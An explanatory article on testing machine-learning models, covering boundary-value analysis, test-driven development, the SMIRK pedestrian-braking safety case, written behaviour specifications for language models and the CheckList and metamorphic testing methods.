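# Testing machine-learning models before deployment: setting limits early, finding edge cases, and why AI testing lags ordinary software testing

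## Software tests and learned programs

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A machine-learning model is also a program, since it takes an input and computes an output, but an automatic procedure derives its rules from examples instead of a person writing them. Banks use such models to flag fraud, hospitals use them to help read scans, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, answer questions and operate other software. Developers test these models before release, using many methods borrowed from ordinary programming. The methods fit awkwardly because they were developed for programs whose intended behavior somebody could state.

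### Tests for ordinary code

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and an oracle, which is whatever tells the tester whether the output is right. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle is the rules of the calendar, which confirm that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem.

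A shop's refund policy makes a fuller example. The shop approves refunds of up to $100 automatically and sends larger ones to an employee. In the programming language Python, the policy fits in two lines:

```
def approve_refund(amount):
    return 0 < amount <= 100
```

"Up to $100" does not settle what happens to zero or to a negative amount, so the programmer had to ask, and the shop chose to refuse both. (A negative refund would take money from the customer.)

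*Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus from ISTQB, an international board that certifies testers, gives the usual names for the levels of testing. A unit test checks one piece of code in isolation. For example, it calls the refund function with 100 and checks for an approval. An integration test checks the connections between pieces. If the shop's web page sends amounts in cents while the function takes dollars, both pieces can pass their unit tests and the shop will still refuse every refund above one dollar. System tests cover the whole product. Acceptance tests check whether the product meets the need it was bought for, ideally with its future users doing the testing. Here, the shop's staff would put through some refunds and see whether the money arrives. A regression test, at any of these levels, checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.

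Nobody can try every amount, and boundary-value analysis is a method for choosing which ones to test. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, start by dividing the possible inputs into ranges whose values the program should treat alike. For the refund function, counting in whole cents, these are $0.00 and below, $0.01 to $100.00, and $100.01 and above. The tester then picks inputs at the edges of the ranges, because programmers tend to set a limit slightly too high or too low, or forget it. A two-value analysis tests each edge value and its nearest neighbor in the adjacent range. A three-value analysis tests each edge value and its neighbors on both sides.

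Testing the extra neighbor can catch more mistakes. Hamburg and Roman tried ten wrong versions of a check that a login name has at least six characters, each with the wrong comparison sign. Names of five and six characters exposed eight of them, and it took names of four and seven characters to expose the other two. For the refund function too, each of the five inputs below catches a mistake that the other four miss.

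| Input | Required result | Faulty condition that only this input exposes |
|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | approve | `amount == 100` |
| $100.00 | approve | `0 < amount < 100` |
| $100.01 | refuse | `0 < amount < 101` |
| $0.00 | refuse | `0 <= amount <= 100` |
| −$0.01 | refuse | `amount != 0 and amount <= 100` |

Five tests are still not enough. A version that approves only refunds of at least one dollar passes all five but fails a test at $0.01, the other neighbor of zero. The method also works only if the output changes visibly at the boundary. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1% of each trade but never less than €1. The rule changes at €100, but the fee is €1.00 at both €99.99 and €100.02, so tests there cannot show which rule the program applied. The tester has to test €99.49 and €100.50, where the two rules give different fees.

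In test-driven development, programmers write each test before the code that passes it. Kent Beck, who revived the method in the 1990s, describes the cycle in *Canon TDD*. The programmer lists the situations the new behavior must handle, turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidies the code if needed, and returns to the list. For the refund function, the first test might require approval at $99.99. It fails because the function does not exist yet, so the programmer writes one that approves everything. The next test requires refusal at $100.01 and fails, so the programmer adds the upper limit. The test at zero also fails, so the programmer adds the lower limit. Once every test passes, the programmer might give the figure 100 a name, so that a later change of policy means editing one line.

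Beck warns against copying the program's output into the test as the expected answer, because that removes the double check. Mughal and Bilal make the same point about oracles derived from existing code, which catch later changes but not mistakes already present. Whether writing tests first produces better software than writing them afterwards is an empirical question, but in either order the expected answer has to come from somewhere other than the code.

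### How training produces a program

Suppose now that the shop has no written limit, only ten thousand past requests and the decision an employee made on each. It could train a model on them. A very simple one has two adjustable numbers, *w* and *b*, and for a refund of *a* dollars it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The shop approves the refund if *p* is at least 0.5.

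Training begins with arbitrary values for *w* and *b*. The training program takes a past request, computes *p*, and compares it with the employee's decision *y*, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. To shrink the difference, it subtracts η(p − y) from *b* and η(p − y)a from *w*, where η is a small step size. If a $110 request that the employee refused gets 0.4, both numbers go down and the next $110 request will score lower. The program goes through all the examples many times, until the numbers barely change or the developer stops it.

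Say it stops at w = −0.30 and b = 30.6. Those two numbers are all that the shop's examples have put into the program. Neither is a refund limit, but with a model this small a reader can calculate one by dividing 30.6 by 0.30, which gives $102, the amount at which *p* crosses 0.5. Neural networks, the models used for image recognition and chatbots, are produced by the same kind of adjustment to millions or billions of numbers, and no such division recovers the rule from them. A shop that uses a large language model can write "approve refunds up to $100" in the prompt, the instructions that accompany each request. But that sentence is an input to the model, not a line of its program, and nothing guarantees that the computation will compare the amount with 100 as the Python function does.

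People accept this because they use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, whose description can refer to a section of the tax code, with one that transcribes speech, whose description is little more than "return the text spoken". Whether a transcript is good enough depends on its use, so Kästner prefers to ask whether a model fits its purpose and avoids calling it correct or buggy. A calendar function that is right for 99% of dates has a bug, but a model that is right on 90% of its test cases may be a good one, and a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject it.

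Counting right answers only helps if the cases are new to the model. With enough adjustable numbers, training can produce something close to a lookup table, which gets every training example right but is useless on anything else. Developers call this overfitting, and they guard against it by splitting the data into three sets. They adjust the model's numbers on the training set. They use the validation set to compare candidate models and choose settings such as model size or training time. Because they pick the model that scores best on the validation set, that score is too high, so they also keep back a test set, which Kästner says they should ideally use only once, on the final model.

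All three sets normally come from the same collection, which limits what the final score can show. If the shop's ten thousand requests all date from December, so do the ones in the test set, and a high score is evidence only that the model handles December requests well.

### Four things to test

*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, locates faults in the data, the training code, and the software libraries that code uses. The libraries can count as part of the training code. The trained model also needs tests, as does the harness, the ordinary code that feeds a model its inputs, runs its tools and acts on its outputs.

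- In the data, a typical fault is a wrong label, such as an approval that an employee recorded as a refusal. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) lists noisy labels among the subtler data problems, next to cruder ones such as a number in a yes-or-no field.
- In the training code, a typical fault is leakage, where the same records land in both the training set and the test set and the score then partly measures memory. Yan, in *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, checks for it by joining the two sets, deleting duplicate rows and seeing whether the count has dropped. Yan also trains on ten easily separated rows and requires a perfect score on those same rows, because code that cannot memorize ten rows is probably broken.
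- In the trained model, a typical fault is a false pattern. Jeremy Jordan, a software engineer, gives the example of a house-price model that raises its estimate when a tester makes the house smaller. The data had no column for location, and small homes were more common in expensive cities. A validation set drawn from the same data would have the same pattern, so the overall score would not reveal the fault.
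- In the harness, a typical fault is a mismatch with the machine that will run the model, for instance a different version of a library. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, recommends trying each new model in an isolated copy of the server first.

The harness and most of the training code are ordinary software, so the methods described above work well on them. The shop can run its five boundary tests on any code that handles the refund before or after the model. The data and the trained model are harder to test, because no line in either corresponds to the rule being tested.

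### Is training a form of test-driven development?

Training a model looks much like writing tests before code, because the examples exist before the model does and training continues until the model reproduces enough of them. Braun's *Machine Learning As The Ultimate Test Driven Development* takes this comparison literally, treating the programmer's tests as a specification in the form of code and the collected examples as a specification in the form of inputs and desired outputs. Overfitting also has a counterpart in programming. A programmer could pass every test by writing a special case for each test input, but the result would be worthless for the same reason as a memorized training set.

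In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) work the idea out in more detail. They treat the training procedure as the programmer and the training data as the test suite. When an early version of the model fails too many tests, the procedure replaces it with a revised version, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving or reaches a threshold. A second cycle around the first uses the test set as its test suite, and the developer replaces the finished model with a stronger one if it fails too many of those cases. They write the check in each cycle as a programmer's test that passes if the model gets at least 90% of the examples right.

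Braun uses the comparison to urge teams to build their evaluation before their model, which is sound advice. The comparison also explains how people can develop a program they cannot specify. But it does not hold for what the tests are or what passing them achieves.

A programmer chooses test cases for what they would reveal. Beck deliberately lists a service that times out and a missing record, however rarely either occurs. Training examples, as Braun says, are collected rather than designed, so they are a sample of whatever happened. Ten thousand past refunds may include hundreds at $20 and none at $100.01. They almost certainly include no negative ones, since no customer asks for a negative refund. The sample is therefore likely to lack the inputs that boundary-value analysis would pick first.

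The examples also contain errors, sometimes many. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the validation images of ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The check found errors in 68 tasks, and 47 of those remained after BIRD's maintainers updated the benchmark. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports wrong reference answers for 5.1% of 4,308 English questions, but the rate ranges from 0.1% in a set of reasoning problems to 13.4% in a set of web questions, where answers go out of date or allow several readings. These figures cover answer keys used for evaluation, so they do not measure errors in training data, but they show that errors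 can remain in a data set despite heavy use.

In test-driven development, a wrong test usually gets noticed because every test must pass and somebody has to write code to satisfy it. With a 90% threshold, a model can pass without satisfying every test. Panichella and Liem point out that developers do not want a perfect score even on the training data, since it would imply overfitting. Some failures therefore always remain, and each may be a hard case or a wrong label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 61% of the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were the kind of hard case testers look for: correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present.

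Unit tests do not determine how a program behaves between the tested examples either. Endless different functions could pass the same five tests, and Kästner concedes that complete specifications are rare in ordinary software too. But in ordinary software, a programmer writes one general condition that a colleague can read and check for every amount at once. Training produces no readable condition. Panichella and Liem note that repeating the same training on the same data can even produce models whose internal numbers and outputs differ. They liken a new version of a model to a rewrite of the project by an independent team. After such a rewrite, somebody has to test again to protect Beck's first aim for the cycle, which is to keep everything that used to work working.

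The two-number refund model shows that a model can match every past decision and still fail boundary tests. Suppose the employees approved every past request up to $95, refused every one from $110 upward, and received none in between. The model, with its crossing point at $102, then agrees with all ten thousand decisions and would pass any test drawn from them. On the five boundary tests, it gets $99.99 and $100.00 right but wrongly approves the other three, including the negative refund, to which it assigns an approval probability of almost exactly 1.

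## Setting limits before building

The refund shop would have caught those three wrong approvals if it had written down its $100 limit and tested the model against it. A refund limit is a single number, but a model that detects pedestrians requires many more decisions, and the car and aircraft industries have an established routine for making them. Engineers list what could go wrong, write down the conditions in which the system may operate, and state what it must do inside and outside those conditions. Then they decide how often it may fail and work out what the data must contain.

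In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed this routine for SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers, a group of Swedish research institutes and engineering companies, warn against installing it in a real vehicle. They published it with its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They knew of no earlier completely open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system.

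### Hazards and operating conditions

A hazard is a way the system could contribute to harm. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. For each hazard, they judged how bad the harm could be and whether the driver could still prevent it. A missed pedestrian may well die, but the driver can brake. Ghost braking is somewhat less severe but can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. Both hazards therefore needed a limit, since a limit only on missed pedestrians would have allowed a car that brakes for everything.

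The next document is the operational design domain, the written conditions under which the makers intend the system to work. SMIRK's main conditions are these:

- The road is single-lane asphalt with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, in open green countryside.
- The car travels at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic.
- At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.
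- It is a clear day with the sun overhead, and the sensors are clean.

Borg and colleagues kept the domain this small on purpose, so that they could finish a complete safety case for it.

Such limits are easy to get wrong. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a model used during takeoff and specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, or four-tenths of the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they forgot a requirement and will discover in operation that the real limit is nearer Mach 0.5.

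A missing condition is harder to notice than a wrong number. The specification in this example lists speed and altitude but leaves out air temperature, which affects the Mach number. On a warm day, speed and altitude can both be within limits and the model can still respond wrongly, because it was trained on flights in colder air. A monitor that checks only the listed conditions will not catch this.

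An omission of this kind contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit her at night as she walked a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification alternated between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

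The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. A written requirement that the software handle people crossing anywhere would have given the testers a case to run, though it would not by itself have produced better software.

### Behavior inside the limits and beyond them

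Inside its domain, SMIRK must begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues defined "imminent" as less than four seconds to collision at current speeds, as calculated from the radar. They took the figure from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances. They then split the requirement in two because its halves concern different hazards. The "if" half became a requirement to recognize every pedestrian under the four-second threshold, and the "only if" half a requirement to reject anything that does not resemble the training data.

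Kaakai and colleagues want a model to respond correctly even when one condition is at its most extreme permitted value, and also at the corners, where several conditions are at their extremes together. They use "edge case" only for the first situation, though the term usually means any rare or extreme input. Testers can skip corners that cannot occur. For example, no aircraft will be standing still at 15,000 feet before takeoff, because no airport has a runway at that altitude.

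Some inputs will fall outside the domain. The software around the model can block them, switch to another function, or discard outputs outside a plausible range. In the takeoff example, the designers have too little data from below sea level, so they limit the model to airports at or above sea level. The aircraft may still take off from a lower airport, and the component that contains the model then has to switch to another function.

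SMIRK has an anomaly detector for this purpose, a second model that compresses and reconstructs each image. It reconstructs images poorly when they differ from its training data, and if the error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK does not brake. Not braking is a reasonable fallback only in a car with a driver. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so it will not brake for a pedestrian rejected by mistake. Borg and colleagues could adopt this rule only because their narrow domain never contains more than one object.

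### From a tolerable accident rate to an error rate

Since no model is right every time, the makers also have to decide how many errors to accept. SMIRK, for example, must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 meters. Borg and colleagues adapted most of their limits from an earlier study of pedestrian detection and took one from an example in a guide to writing safety cases. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) observes that the earlier study explains little about how its figures follow from a safety goal. Pai also shows how to calculate such a figure for an aircraft system.

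The system warns pilots who are taxiing toward a No Entry sign. Aviation guidance tolerates a failure with minor consequences about once in 1,000 flight hours. Safety engineers divided that allowance among the parts of the system, and the sign detector's share came to 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. A failure here means the detector does not report a sign that is present.

The model gets more than one look at each sign. It examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and ordinary code reports a sign if the model has found one in at least 6 of them. The detector therefore fails when the model misses the sign in 7 or more images. If the model misses it in any one image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, then

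P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the 12 images the model misses. Take p = 0.1. The chance of exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.000047, and the chances of 8 to 12 misses add only about 0.000003. The total is 5 failures in 100,000, a quarter of the allowance. At p = 0.124 the sum reaches the full 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which leaves a margin.

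A system that is allowed to fail only 0.02% of the time can thus contain a model that fails on a tenth of its images. The model's permitted error rate depends heavily on the code around it. By the same formula, the permitted rate rises to about 17% if the code requires only five detections and drops to about 8% if it requires seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes the system more likely to report a sign that is not there, a problem Pai leaves for later work.

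The assumption of independence is doubtful. Consecutive images of a sign are nearly identical, so if low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the model misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, and a 10% miss rate per image becomes a 10% failure rate per sign, 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts that the images are not independent but defends the formula as a way to set requirements, provided that testers later check the system on real, dependent images. That check is necessary because a model that misses the sign in 10% of single images would be safe if its misses were scattered but unsafe if they were bunched together. The limit of 2 in 10,000 therefore has to remain a separate requirement, although proving statistically that a system meets such a low rate takes a great deal of testing.

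### Requirements for the data

A programmer can write a limit such as "less than four seconds" directly into code, but a model has to learn from examples what a pedestrian looks like, so some of its requirements have to become requirements for the examples. Borg and colleagues group their data requirements under four headings. The data must be relevant (images of roads inside the domain, taken from the car's camera position), complete (every distance from 10 to 100 meters, every angle of an upright pedestrian), balanced (by gender and age) and accurate (every pedestrian correctly labeled). Some of the requirements they borrowed had asked for a "sufficient" range of examples, and they removed that word to make the requirements more specific.

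They also drew up a table that traces each requirement for the model to the data it depends on. The limit on missed pedestrians, for instance, depends on having images of every type of pedestrian in the domain. The requirement to locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimeters depends on having images that cover all distances, and on the boxes that mark pedestrians in the training images. Each box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest such box.

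The simulator then produced images of eight human figures, each walking or running through 616 scenarios that varied in speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road, which should not trigger braking. The human figures all moved at 1 to 4 meters per second, although one of the data requirements was to include figures standing still.

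The team divided the data by figure, training the model on three adults in casual or business clothes and keeping a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for the final test. This made the test harder than one on new images of the figures used in training. Engineers who had not built the model carried it out.

Writing down operating conditions can also expose faults in existing data. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system that detects drones entering a protected area. Under its written operating conditions, a drone is equally likely to appear anywhere in the image. In the original data set, however, 70% of the objects were in a small area at the center, so a model trained on it might have learned to expect drones there and missed those just entering from the side. Without the written condition, the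 team would have had little reason to see this as a fault. To spread the objects out, they pasted the images into larger backgrounds and cropped them at random. Together with other alterations, this more than tripled the size of the data set.

### How SMIRK did against its limits

The final test set had 208,884 images. The table compares four of the numerical limits with the results, first for the pedestrian model alone and then with the anomaly detector switched on.

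| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector fixed this, but the detector also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 meters rose from 165 to 2,927. Both hazards needed a limit because reducing one increased the other.

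Almost all of the added misses involved the road worker. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of images in which the system missed him from 54 to 2,600, compared with 74 to 87 for the businesswoman. The overall miss rate stayed within its limit, but SMIRK must also recognize pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and an average over all pedestrian figures is a poor test of that.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row of the table casts doubt on this. They originally required 99% of five-image sequences to have no more than one miss, so at most 1% could have more. In the results, they compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3%. The discrepancy may be an oversight, but a limit set in advance is useful only if the results are judged against it.

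They then tested the whole system in the simulator. They divided each condition into a few ranges, such as near, medium and far, which gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians. They ran 25 of these, chosen so that every pair of ranges occurred together at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 meters ahead ran toward a car traveling at 16 meters per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her. All 25 runs count as passes, including the two collisions, because the requirement is only to begin braking in time. In 13 further scenarios with basic shapes, SMIRK never braked for a shape.

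The fastest pedestrian in the 25 scenarios moved at 3 meters per second, or 10.8 km/h. A second round varied all the numbers randomly by up to 10%, so the top speed could reach only about 11.9 km/h, still below the domain's limit of 15 km/h. Boundary-value analysis would have included a test at 15 km/h.

SMIRK's safety case also does not cover night, rain, other traffic, groups of people, anyone sitting or lying on the road, or deliberate attempts to fool the system. The objects that SMIRK correctly ignored were plain geometric shapes, so the tests give little evidence of how it would respond to a deer. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues defined only scenarios that the simulator could run. Even for this limited scope, the framework they followed called for 34 separate pieces of evidence.

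### Written specifications for language models

Developers of language models write down limits in a behavior specification, which some companies call a constitution. It describes how a model should respond to users, including what it should refuse and how it should treat disputed topics. It serves partly as an operational design domain, because it identifies requests the model should not fulfill and describes what to do instead. Developers also use it in training, for example by having other models score answers against its principles. OpenAI's Model Spec consists of principles, rules and worked examples, without failure rates like SMIRK's.

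Principles expressed in words can contradict each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such contradictions. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier research had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests in which serving one value meant sacrificing the other. They also generated versions in which the user clearly favors one side. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. This produced more than 410,000 requests, and the main analysis covers about 300,000 that differ enough from one another.

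Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how far each answer favored each value, from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme support, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

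Models from different companies may disagree just because their makers want different things, so the researchers tested five OpenAI models that shared one specification, the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three models from different companies judged each answer against the full specification, and the majority decided whether it complied. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of 1,000 requests over which they disagreed strongly. When all five fail on the same request, the specification may allow no acceptable answer.

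Zhang and colleagues read through examples and found several that fit this explanation. For some risky but possibly legitimate questions, answering violated the safety rules, but refusing violated the principle "assume best intentions". They also found gaps in the specification. In one example, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense, and all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. All five passed because the specification gave no basis for preferring one response to the other.

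The judges often disagreed as well. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a homeschool science curriculum omitted evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate. A specification that allows both readings is a poor oracle because it doesn't determine whether the answer passed.

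These percentages do not show how often ordinary users run into a contradiction, because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke one. The models or the judges, rather than the document, may have caused some of the unanimous failures. Three of the five researchers worked at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship program. But anyone can check the contradictions by reading the rules side by side, and a developer can use the same method to find rules that need another example or an order of priority.

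*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that if a conflict between principles remains unresolved, the annotators and algorithms that rank answers during training have to choose between the principles themselves. They end up setting an unwritten limit, one answer at a time.

### Systems whose conditions nobody can list

This assumes that somebody can list the conditions, which seems hopeless for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. It is difficult even for systems with narrower uses. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often give the range of a single condition but struggle to describe how conditions interact, particularly when weather is involved.

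Their answer is to derive the domain from records of past operation. Each recorded situation is a point, described by numbers such as speed and altitude, and has an influence that is 1 at the point itself and fades with distance. For a new situation *x*, the method combines the influences α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

The score is close to 1 if *x* lies near at least one record, or moderately near many. A situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine situations, such as 10%.

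Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they already knew. With 622,110 recorded situations for the part that handles vertical movement, more than 99% of the test situations that the method accepted were inside the domain. But the method accepted only 59% of the test situations that were inside the domain, and only 46% for the part that handles horizontal movement, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

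The derived domain is therefore cautious about unfamiliar situations, but that doesn't make it safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. A dangerous situation that occurs often in the records ends up inside the domain unless somebody excludes it. Applied to the refund shop, the method would probably leave a gap between $95 and $110, where no past requests fall, and the shop would still have to decide what happens at $100. The method also needs conditions expressed as numbers, and no agreed set of numbers describes a conversation.

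Developers can instead narrow what the system may be used for. Belcaid and colleagues found that a distant airplane or helicopter can look like a drone, and they propose forbidding installation of their system near airports to make the confusion rare enough. The shop could similarly let its chatbot handle only refunds and deliveries and pass every other request to an employee. This works better than deriving the domain from data when the limit has to reflect a decision about safety, because a person makes that decision explicitly. It also makes the system less useful, and something still has to recognize the requests that fall outside the limit. That may be another model, which can make errors too. SMIRK's anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that its developers switched it off for objects less than 10 meters away.

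A company that puts a language model to one purpose can narrow its use in this way. The developer of a general-purpose model can do this only partly, because customers pay for its breadth. That developer can still start from hazards, because a list of harms to prevent can be much shorter than a list of situations that might lead to them. SMIRK's makers needed only two hazards for 2,430 combinations of conditions. A chatbot's developer can specify that it must not help anyone build a weapon, even without predicting how people will ask. The testers will then have to search for those requests themselves.

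## Tests without a single right answer

A written requirement can become a test only if the tester has an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. The refund function can only approve or refuse, but a chatbot can decline a refund in thousands of acceptable ways, too many to list. Testers therefore use weaker checks than comparison with an exact output. They choose inputs so simple that the answer is obvious, compare the outputs for two related inputs, check one property that every acceptable output must have, or give the output to a grader.

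### The CheckList method

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted several ideas from software testing to models that process language. Their method, CheckList, starts with a table whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as understanding negation or coping with typing errors, and whose columns are types of test. One of their examples is sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral.

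A minimum functionality test is a set of short inputs whose right answers are beyond dispute. The tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", lists words for each slot, and has a program produce every combination. A sentiment model must label both "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service" as negative. Testing many combinations matters because a model may handle "didn't" but not "can't say I".

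An invariance test changes something irrelevant in the input and requires the prediction to stay the same. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a real tweet to an airline should not change the prediction. A directional test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet must not make its score more positive. Neither test requires anyone to label the original tweet. Ribeiro and colleagues ignored changes of 0.1 or less in a model's score.

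In November 2019, they ran such tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. The table shows how often each service failed four of the tests.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Minimum functionality: negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
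| Invariance: another place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional: an added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so these figures do not measure how often the services misjudged ordinary tweets. They do show that an overall score can hide specific weaknesses. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of the sentences in its validation set that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end.

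The services in the table are long out of date, but CheckList also helped people who already tested carefully. The team responsible for Microsoft's service spent about five hours with it and found many bugs they had not known about, although they already had their own tests for negation. In a separate experiment, 18 participants had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. Each group had six people, so the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 may be chance, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the list.

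A template with hundreds of cases produces a failure rate instead of a single pass or fail. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a test of a learned model as a statistical experiment, which needs an acceptable failure rate like SMIRK's.

The same tests work on tables of data. Yan trained a model on passenger records from the Titanic to predict who survived, and then altered the record of one woman in first class. Changing her surname was not supposed to affect her predicted chance of survival, and it didn't. Moving her to third class was supposed to lower the chance, which fell from 1.0 to 0.

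### Metamorphic testing

Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains the idea with a function that squares numbers. A tester who does not know the square of 8,317 still knows that −8,317 must have the same square. Such a rule is a metamorphic relation. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are related in a certain way, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must also be related in a certain way:

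R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In metamorphic testing, the tester takes any input, transforms it into a second one, runs the program on both and reports a failure if the outputs break an expected relation. Once someone has written the transformation and the relation, a computer can apply them to millions of inputs without any labels. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym, which should not change a sentence's sentiment label. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), the relation is that converting a file to another format should not change the substance of what a language model produces from it.

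Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a description of a man implied that he was performing. It answered that the description left this open, which was right because he could have been playing at home. After the input was paraphrased, it answered that the description did imply he was performing. A tester could see that one of the two answers was wrong without knowing the right one. The models broke the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests.

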